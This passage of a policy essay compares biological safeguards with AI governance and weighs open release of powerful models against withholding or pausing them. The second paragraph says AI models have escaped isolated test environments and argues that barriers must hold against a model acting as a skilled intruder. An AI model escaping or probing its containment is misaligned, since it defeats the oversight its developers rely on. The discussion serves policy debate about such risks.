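Several biological safeguards work whether a person or an AI designed the germ. Companies can check orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can track dangerous materials and watch for outbreaks. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend such measures because they do not depend on controlling AI models. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that by late November 2026 the United States had a national policy for screening nucleic acids such as DNA.

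Biological containment methods are harder to apply to AI. A laboratory can keep germs behind filters and sealed doors, and germs can't look for weaknesses in the building. AI companies also use isolated test environments, but models have escaped from them. Developers would need barriers that hold even if the AI understands how they work, and they would need to test those barriers as if the model were a skilled intruder.

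Stopping before the dangerous thing exists could work for both mirror bacteria and superintelligence. People can use today's AI without building superintelligence, just as chemists can use mirror molecules without making mirror bacteria. But governments that wanted to stop superintelligence would have to overcome commercial and military interests that mirror bacteria never attracted.

Whether AI is unique matters most for deciding who should have it. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available so that defenders can use it and no single company or government controls it. They fear that strict limits would leave everyone relying on a few models with the same weaknesses. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project instead wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international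 slowdown, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years.

These policies conflict, and a compromise could fail to achieve the aims of either. Publishing a powerful model is a good way to help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but nobody could recall the copies if the model turned out to be dangerous. Keeping a dangerous model secret is safer but gives its owner more power. Withholding a model is easier to reverse than publishing it, since a company can publish next year what it withheld this year. That favors delaying publication of the few models that might be catastrophic, as long as the delay has an end date and somebody other than the owner decides when it is over.
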